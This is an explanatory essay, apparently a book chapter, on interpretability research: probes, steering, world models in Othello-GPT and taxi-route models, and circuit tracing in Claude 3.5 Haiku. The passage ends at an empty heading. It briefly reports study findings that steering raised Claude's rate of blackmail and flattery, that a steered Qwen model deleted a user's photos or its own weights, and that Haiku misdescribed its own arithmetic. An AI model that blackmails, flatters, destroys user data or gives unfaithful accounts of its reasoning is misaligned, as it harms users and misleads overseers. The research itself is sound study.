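Smoke carries information about fire, but we would not normally say that it represents fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) repeats this standard example. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on philosophy of cognitive science to set out three conditions that an internal state should meet before we say that it represents something, and proposes a test for each. For example, a model might have to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children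 ___ at us".

- **Information.** The state must carry information about the property, here whether the subject is singular or plural. If a probe can predict this from the activations for new sentences, the state meets the condition.
- **Use.** The model must use that information for its task. Researchers remove the information about number and leave everything else in the state as it was. If the model used it, "waves" and "wave" should now be about equally likely. The output has to get worse in the expected way. If the model merely switched from "is" to "was" in a similar sentence, that would not show that it had been using number.
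- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the state to be wrong. Suppose the model chooses "wave", and a probe finds that the state indicates a plural subject, perhaps because "children" is closer to the verb. Researchers change the state to indicate a singular subject. If the model now chooses "waves", its mistake came from a state that misrepresented the man as plural.

The last condition separates representing from merely carrying information. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so information in his sense cannot be false. Because a representation can be false, it can help explain a model's errors as well as its successes.

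A table of word vectors carries information about longitude, but nothing in the table uses it, so the table meets only the first condition. The original probes on Llama-2 also tested only for information. Gurnee and Tegmark went further in a small experiment on one neuron, a single unit in a feed-forward layer, whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed its activity at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed, which begins to show that the model uses the information.

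Philosophers disagree about the details. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the condition on misrepresentation. On this view, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory, but it does not represent the ink, because its owner does not use it for anything related to ink. Someone who consistently misreads the map will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Both accounts require evidence that the system uses the information.

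The hardest part of Harding's test for use is leaving everything else unchanged, because the same activations can carry information about many properties. An intervention meant to remove grammatical number might also scramble information about which words belong together, and the model would then choose the wrong verb form for that reason instead. Harding suggests training probes for other properties and checking that their predictions stay roughly the same after the intervention. Researchers can check only the properties they have thought of, and a successful test supports the claim about number more strongly when they have checked more of them.

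### What steering adds

Steering is a common form of intervention. Researchers take a direction v that they found by probing and add some multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. In Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Barenholtz describes it, the direction for an emotion was the average activation over stories about that emotion minus the average over stories about the other emotions. The researchers removed patterns that were also prominent in neutral dialogues. They report that these directions predict what a character is feeling and influence Claude's behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail or flatters the user. They call the states functional emotions, without implying that Claude feels anything.

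Word vectors cannot reproduce such results, because they have no behaviour to change. But later layers may react to any large disturbance, so a steering experiment needs controls of its own. The pain study has several. Tagliabue and colleagues first steered all 25 models while they completed neutral prompts ending in "I feel:", such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As the steering grew stronger, the models went from expressing vague discomfort to calling themselves worthless failures, and finally to producing repetition or nonsense.

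The researchers then gave a model a choice of two buttons. The model was a 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that they had trained to stop replying that an AI feels no pain. The table gives the percentage of trials in which it chose the first button, without steering and when steered with different directions of equal size.

| Choice | None | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
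| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pain direction clearly affects these choices, far more than a random disturbance does. Steering barely changed the model's accuracy on factual questions (138 of 200 correct with steering, 137 without), so the effect does not come from making the model less capable overall.

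It is much less clear that the direction represents pain. One would expect a system in pain to seek relief, but when told that one button would relieve its pain with no downside, the steered model pressed it 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that this might resemble how animals give up when they cannot escape pain. But if seeking relief and failing to seek it can both count as signs of pain, neither is strong evidence of it. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button in both answers on 52% of prompts, so its choices may not express a preference. The researchers also suggest that steering might make the model play a character who is in pain.

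Steering can also produce effects that the state does not have in ordinary use. The pain direction is active when a user insults the model, but in 560 such choices without steering, the model never pressed the button that deletes the photos. Harding's test for use would involve removing the information from a normal run and checking what the model can no longer do. Adding a large amount of a direction shows that later layers respond to it, but this is weaker evidence of what they normally do with it.

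It is hard to name what a state stands for in other domains too, not only with feelings. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2 whose activity tracks the location of places, and called it a space neuron. When they set its activity to zero, the ten predictions that worsened most were all about climate or temperature. Climate depends heavily on location, so a neuron that represented either one would let researchers decode both, and switching it off would damage many of the same predictions.

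To tell location and climate apart, researchers need cases where the usual link between them fails. Quito is almost on the equator but is cool because it is high in the Andes. If the neuron responded to Quito as it does to cool places far from the equator, that would suggest it represents climate. Anthropic's researchers took a similar approach to emotions, using scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties a model represents if researchers cannot change one in its activations without changing the other.

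## Do language models carry a model of the world, and what would that prove?

A world model is an internal structure that mirrors the states and rules of some domain, and that a system uses to predict or act in it. Someone with a model of chess can keep track of where the pieces are and work out where each could go next. Decoding the latitude of Paris from Llama-2 shows at most that Llama-2 encodes some of the states. Checking the rest is hard for a domain as large as geography, so researchers have turned to small domains in which they know every state and rule.

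### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Black can open with C5, for example, because this traps the white disc on D5 against the black one on E5.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time in new games, up from about 7% before training.

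To check whether the model was just remembering games, the researchers retrained it without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The retrained model's predictions in the test games were still legal 99.98% of the time.

Legal moves alone do not prove that a model keeps track of a board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random would make legal moves more than 99% of the time without tracking the board. Random moves would be illegal much more often in Othello, but Li and colleagues still needed to examine the model's internals to test whether it tracked the board.

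Linear probes trained to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when they used the activations of an untrained model.

The researchers then edited the inner board by adjusting the activations partway through a game until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed. They compared the model's leading predictions with the legal moves on the new board. If D5 changed from white to black on the opening board, for instance, C5 should no longer be among the predictions. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per case, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out, against 2.68 without the edit. Another 1,000 edits created boards that no legal game could reach, and the average there fell from 2.59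 to 0.06. No game in the training data leads to such a board, so the model cannot have memorised which moves usually follow it.

This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT has learned more than which moves tend to follow which. A giant lookup table like Block's would have a separate entry for every sequence of moves and no editable state for any particular square.

### Mine and yours

Linear probes did badly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model stores the board in an essentially non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. A linear probe then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% with black and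 white labels. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% with the same kind of labels on 58,000 positions.

A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. For any disc, let s be +1 if it is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

c = s × t

No weighted sum of s and t always equals their product, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from them. A probe with an extra layer can learn to multiply them, so the earlier probes probably recovered the colours by doing part of the calculation themselves.

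"Mine" and "yours" suit the task well because the rule for trapping discs is then the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found evidence for this coding that doesn't depend on the probes, in attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. They could also flip a disc by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, which left only 0.10 errors per case.

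People see the pieces on an Othello board as black and white. Researchers who tried only linear probes with those labels might have concluded that the model did not represent the board at all, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". A probe may fail because the model lacks the information, or because it organises the information by a concept that the researchers haven't thought of.

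The board explains only part of the model's play. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computes the legal moves correctly before the layer where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have simpler methods for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use more than one method at once.

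Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven models, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also mapped the models' activations onto one another and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But this test compares the models with each other, not with the board, and the models compared had trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models trained on that few still made illegal moves more than a quarter of the time. The similarity shows that different networks learn much the same thing from the same games, which could include the same mistakes.

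### A map of Manhattan

The street-map study by Vafa and colleagues shows that a model can pass the usual tests for a world model but fail harder ones. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan to generate routes, and wrote each as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that are shortest when street lengths are slightly altered, and a third on random walks.

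The new tests produce two scores, compression and distinction. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, it can continue in the same ways after either route. The compression score is the share of such pairs of routes for which the model allows the same continuations. If two taxis are in different situations, some continuations are possible for one but not the other. The distinction score is the share of these continuations that the model gets right. All figures are percentages.

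| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly shortest | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

(The first column is rounded. No model was perfect.)

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, but it often failed after detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours.

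Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions. It contained streets at impossible angles and streets that would have to pass above others. As a control, they drew a map from correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional random errors.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines this model's internals and reaches a different conclusion. It reports that the model does contain a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan, and that interventions show the model uses the map to navigate. If so, the tangle in the drawing came not from the map itself but from how the model used it, perhaps from errors in tracking its position. The compression score is also very strict, since a single disagreement between two routes fails the pair. Here internal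 evidence undercuts an inference from behaviour, because a model with a good map can still give bad directions. The finding doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest routes, which did much worse on every new test.

### From orbits to gravity

Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and could predict them very well. Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to much else:

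F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r². Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go next with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it briefly on a new task) to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used masses, distances and forces should learn this from a few examples. But when it was given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

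The researchers next fine-tuned the model on thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. The program found Newton's formula every time when it searched the predictions of a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

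The five different formulas are much better evidence that the model did not use Newton's law than that it had five laws of its own. Vafa and colleagues say that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but that may go too far. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and the same kind of solar system, and a search for a formula could return a different answer each time because there was no simple formula to find.

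They also ran a small test on three large language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the missing forces. Most results were poor, although Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training text. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have been able to solve the problem but failed to recognise it.

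Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the first model received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

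Their models predicted orbits well, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they could use. When a model could use the last 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are too few to trace out a curve, but they give the planet's location and velocity, which are what Newton's laws require. The 100-position "Keplerian" model was better at predicting far ahead, so accurate prediction didn't require the deeper law. Liu and colleagues only decoded these quantities and didn't change them to see whether the models use them.

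### How both sets of results can hold

A model can track states well but represent the rules poorly. Even for the taxi models that failed the new tests, a probe could identify the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. These models represented the taxi's location fairly well, but not how the streets connect away from the usual routes.

The training data also matters. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Othello-GPT, the version trained on random games did well, and its play was nearly perfect even after forced detours. Another version, trained on games from real championships, failed the tests and couldn't handle the detours. Strong players and drivers in a hurry cover only a small part of the possible positions and routes, so a model that learns from them can predict well without learning the rest. Random play is less natural but covers the rules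 more thoroughly. The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared four ways of training on the taxi data, and its own method did best, with a compression score of 71%.

A language model may also have several partial models of the world rather than one that it uses for everything. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models on new tasks about Othello and found that the models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When a model had to reproduce the whole board, it often got some squares wrong without changing which moves were legal. But earlier training on Othello clearly helped. A model with that training correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that learned this task from scratch. So the model had learned a good deal about the board, but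 it did not automatically apply all of it to new questions.

Othello-GPT has the design of a language model but isn't trained on human text, so these results aren't direct evidence about models that are. The street-map study included one test of such models, on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, its judgments about what could follow matched in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, a language model trained on text about many subjects probably models some domains well and others roughly, and relies on shortcuts elsewhere, so researchers have to test each domain separately.

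### Would a world model amount to understanding?

In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as compelling evidence that language models build world models, and concluded that to some extent they understand the world. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) reject this inference, arguing that tracking objects, their states and the rules by which they change falls short of human understanding. They do not deny that AI could understand things.

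Their clearest example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is an imagined network of dominoes that spring back up after falling, arranged to work as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes at the entrance and tips over the first. Dominoes fall along one stretch if the network finds a divisor, and along another if it doesn't. Someone then points to a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls.

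A world model of the dominoes would track each one and could predict exactly which will fall. Using it, we could say that this domino stayed up because its neighbour did, and so on back along the chain. This is true, but it misses the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics, where a person can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order.

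One could reply that the world model should include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and say it makes the theory impossible to refute. Whenever a world model seems to lack understanding, its defenders can supply what is missing by adding another abstract state.

That complaint is unfair because researchers have to find a state in the network before they can claim it is there. Suppose a network learned to predict the dominoes. Researchers could look for a state that separates primes from other numbers, change it, and see whether the network now predicts that the other stretch will fall. They could repeat this with numbers outside the training data. If the network was only following the dominoes one by one, the experiment would probably fail. The Othello work shows that such claims can be tested. "Mine" is an abstraction that appears neither in the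 list of moves nor in the colour of a disc, and the evidence favoured it over the more obvious alternative.

The example therefore shows that a model of the dominoes is not enough to understand the computer, but not that a model which also included numbers and divisors would be insufficient. Gupta and Pruthi are right, though, that we can't tell what a system understands just from knowing that it has a world model, because that depends on what the model represents. Understanding also comes in degrees. Kepler surely understood something about the planets, though less than Newton did.

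*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further, holding that no world model could supply meaning, because such a model's significance depends entirely on how humans interpret it. The Othello edits count against part of this claim, since changing the inner board changes the model's moves whether or not anyone interprets the board. Whether this causal role is enough for understanding depends on which account of understanding one accepts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same system may qualify on one account and not on another.

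## Can circuits show whether a model reasons, recalls or uses shortcuts?

In the Othello and street-map experiments, researchers guessed what a model might represent and then looked for it. Guessing is harder for the steps between a question and its answer, because a model may take steps no person would think of. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method researchers can use to look for these steps without guessing them first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024.

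### From a prompt to a graph

A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore begin by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward steps using features that people can more easily recognise. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Training makes this total as small as possible:

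total = copying error + λ × penalty for using many features

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the transcoder could use thousands of features at once, and nobody could follow what it did. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

Replacing the feed-forward steps with the transcoder gives a replacement model that is easier to read than the original but doesn't match it perfectly. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time, in a test that left out easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. So for each prompt they study, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors and reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine where each position gets its information. The corrected version then gives exactly the same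 output as the original on that prompt, though nobody can interpret the corrections.

The next step is to draw a graph of influences for that one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely next tokens. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = a × w

where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection from s to t on this prompt. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. If three arrows of strength 3, 2 and −1 lead to a feature, its total input is 4, and it becomes active if that is above its threshold. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about a fifth of what the graph explains. The researchers then group related features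 by hand, for example putting several features about Texas together.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original model's activations and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

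Lindsey and colleagues tested both steps in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

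This confirms that the model reasoned in two steps, at least in the weak sense that it formed an intermediate result and used it. It rules out the possibility that the model only recited a stored sentence about Dallas, because such a sentence would have no replaceable part that stands for the state. But it does not show that the model relied only on the two steps. The graph also contains direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a shortcut exists alongside the two-step route.

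Recall can also involve more than one route. Ameisen and colleagues studied how the 18-layer model, Haiku's smaller counterpart, completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One route runs from features for Jordan to features for basketball, and another runs from the word "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. Suppressing the start of either route made "basketball" much less likely but had less effect on the other route.

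Lindsey and colleagues found mechanisms working in parallel for almost every prompt they studied, so a single answer can come partly from reasoning and partly from a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make this central to their account in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that models combine memorised fragments, shallow associations and more general mechanisms, so we should ask which of these a model uses in a given task rather than which kind of system it is.

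### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model produces one token at a time, they had expected Haiku to write most of the line and choose a rhyme only at the end.

The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the model's choice of "like", which leads up to the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In one poem, a second line about a "peaceful night" became one about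 a meadow's "verdant green". In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

The experiments confirm that the model chose the rhyme for this couplet in advance and wrote towards it. They rule out that it improvised until the last word, and they refute the general argument that a system trained to predict the next token cannot prepare for later ones. They do not show that Haiku always writes poems this way. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had no features for the other words or because the model sometimes improvises. Whether choosing a word in advance counts as an intention depends on what an intention requires.

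### Adding 36 and 59

In the third case, the model gave a correct answer but a false explanation of how it got there. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by parallel routes. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which promotes sums ending in 5. Another works with approximate sizes and activates features for a sum of about 92. Together, the routes favour 95.

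Interventions on Haiku mostly affected one route at a time. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as it would if it kept the size of the sum but added 9 and 9 in the last place. They warn against reading too much into such neat results, because suppressing the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same parallel routes, so the model's explanation is not a reliable description of its method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped the addition circuit separately. The graph may have missed a carrying step, since error nodes can hide part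 of a calculation, but the approximate route gives the tens without one.

The internal evidence does support the more important behavioural claim, that Haiku can calculate. The table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in astronomical tables, columns of costs and journal citations. For example, the model can predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. We would not expect a model that had only memorised "36 + 59 = 95" to use the same feature in a bibliography.

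### General methods and rules of thumb

Some small networks learn arithmetic by a compact general method. Neel Nanda and others found that networks trained only on modular addition turn numbers into angles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which after one full turn leaves 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network can combine the angles α and β with the identity

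cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar one for the sine. This works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data.

Such networks first memorise their training examples. After much more training, they suddenly begin to solve new ones, a change researchers call grokking. By some measures the networks become simpler at this point, as if a general method had replaced a long list of memorised sums.

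Large language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic less tidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, chiefly the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. About 200 neurons in each of its middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to reproduce most of its behaviour on short sums. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds when the result lies between 150 and 180 and promotes all the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. No single neuron determines the answer, but different neurons each promote 158 a little, and together they make it the model's top choice.

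To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and fell less on other sums. Switching off neurons for several relevant rules at once reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number chosen at random from irrelevant ones. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. In Pythia, another of the four models, they found that the rules developed gradually, without a sudden change like grokking, and were already responsible for most of the correct answers early in training.

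They also looked at the sums that Llama 3 got wrong. On average, the rules supported the correct answer slightly less in these sums than in the ones it got right, though no fewer rules were relevant. The researchers acknowledge that people chose the categories of rule, and that the models read a number such as 226 as one token. A model that received each digit separately might learn something closer to the schoolbook method.

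### What later work found

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, and a later version of Llama, but reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10, for example, carries the last digit. A line and a circle together make a helix, and they argue that the models add two numbers by rotating helices, much as the small networks add angles. Removing the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. For some other tasks, including division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix explained less than a more general summary of the activations.

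The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels. Someone looking at a helix one piece at a time would expect to see features for last digits and approximate sizes. Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly compatible with both accounts, though circles do not explain some of the features they found, such as one for numbers starting with 95. In their part of a joint report by several organisations, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen warn that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate table entries. A graph for 36 + 59 traces one calculation, so researchers usually have to compare many graphs to find a general pattern.

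In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the same mechanism when the wording changes. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words, identified the 1% of feed-forward units that mattered most for each format, and measured overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

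| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Average overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | – |
| English words | 36.4 | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9 | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8 | 0.069 |

Models whose circuits for digits and English words overlapped more also did better in English (a correlation of 0.75). On individual problems, a model that hardly used its digit circuit almost always got the answer wrong, but a model that did use it could still fail, so the circuit predicts failure better than success. A simpler measure, how uncertain the model was about its next token, predicted correct answers about as well in English and better in the other languages. But uncertainty doesn't show whether the model is using the same mechanism.

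Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found more sharing in three Llama models, where a common core of neurons handled symbols, word problems and computer code. This may be partly because they identified the neurons only on problems that the models had solved. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. However, these neurons are in layers where a probe can already read the answer, so the copied activity may have supplied the answer. That would show that the formats share a way of expressing answers, but not a way of calculating them.

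A model may also use both heuristics and exact calculation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that heuristics describe how models compare quantities, and that the same models may also calculate exactly.

### Is a large set of rules of thumb reasoning?

Several rough rules can together determine an exact answer. If we know that a sum ends in 5 and lies within 4 of 92, it can only be 95. A system that always got the last digit right and estimated the sum to within 4 would add correctly every time, as long as it combined the two properly. It would also store far less than a table with a separate entry for each sum, because one entry for the last digits 6 and 9 covers 16 + 29, 36 + 59 and many others.

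If reasoning means reaching an answer by forming and using intermediate results, Haiku's addition qualifies. "The sum ends in 5" is an intermediate result, and changing the features that lead to it changes the answer in much the expected way. A stricter definition might require a method that works for numbers of any length. Schoolbook addition meets it, because someone who can add one column and carry can go on to the next. The tracing studies don't show that language models meet it, since Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and Nikankin and colleagues kept numbers and results to about 1,000. Even with numbers below 100, GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums right, so its rules are not a complete method, though the Llama model got 98%.

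The stricter principle may also exclude much of what people do. As Lindsey and colleagues note, many people know 6 + 9 by heart. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head may add 60 and subtract 1. Haiku's false explanation also doesn't settle whether it reasons. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that psychologists have found similar gaps between people's reports of their thinking and the processes that produced their behaviour.

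Models also differ from people in how they do arithmetic. De Varda and colleagues stress that people who learn a sum in digits can normally do it in words, while many of the models they tested could not. People who are unsure of a quick estimate can also check it with the written method. Beckmann and Queloz think models depart from human thought by using many different mechanisms in parallel. These studies did not test people, so we can't learn from them how much of human arithmetic also runs in parallel without our noticing.

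It therefore seems reasonable to say that Haiku works out the sum of 36 and 59, but not that it understands addition as well as someone who can add numbers of any length and explain why the method works. The number of rules it uses matters less than how far they carry over to new cases.

### Does the graph describe the original model?

The main objection to circuit tracing is that its graphs describe the replacement model rather than the original. Šekrst and Geld compare this to studying a mouse to learn about people, which works only if the two are alike in the relevant ways. The two models can produce the same outputs without being alike in those ways.

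The reply, which Šekrst and Geld largely accept, is that researchers test the graph on the original model. Claude itself answered "Sacramento" after the swap. If the Texas step had existed only in the replacement model, changing the corresponding activations in Claude would probably not have produced California's capital. Šekrst and Geld add that this test reduces the problem without removing it, because the transcoder still supplies the features that researchers choose to change.

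The strength of the reply also depends on which effects we consider. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their procedure holds part of the calculation fixed, so some of the predicted changes in other features are bound to occur. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. The interventions can also be unnaturally strong. To make Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual level.

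Ameisen and colleagues compared the two systems more broadly by making the same small changes in both. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more trustworthy for a short connection than for a long chain, unless researchers test the whole chain, as they did for Dallas.

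The graph is also a poor guide to the number of steps. A cross-layer feature can write to many layers at once, so the transcoder tends to shorten chains. On one prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can hide real interactions, such as features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other. The direct arrow from Dallas to Austin could therefore be a real shortcut or several steps that the transcoder has merged. The swap to California is better evidence for the Texas step than the arrow is for the shortcut, although more than one circuit can sometimes fit the results of the same interventions.

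### How often tracing works

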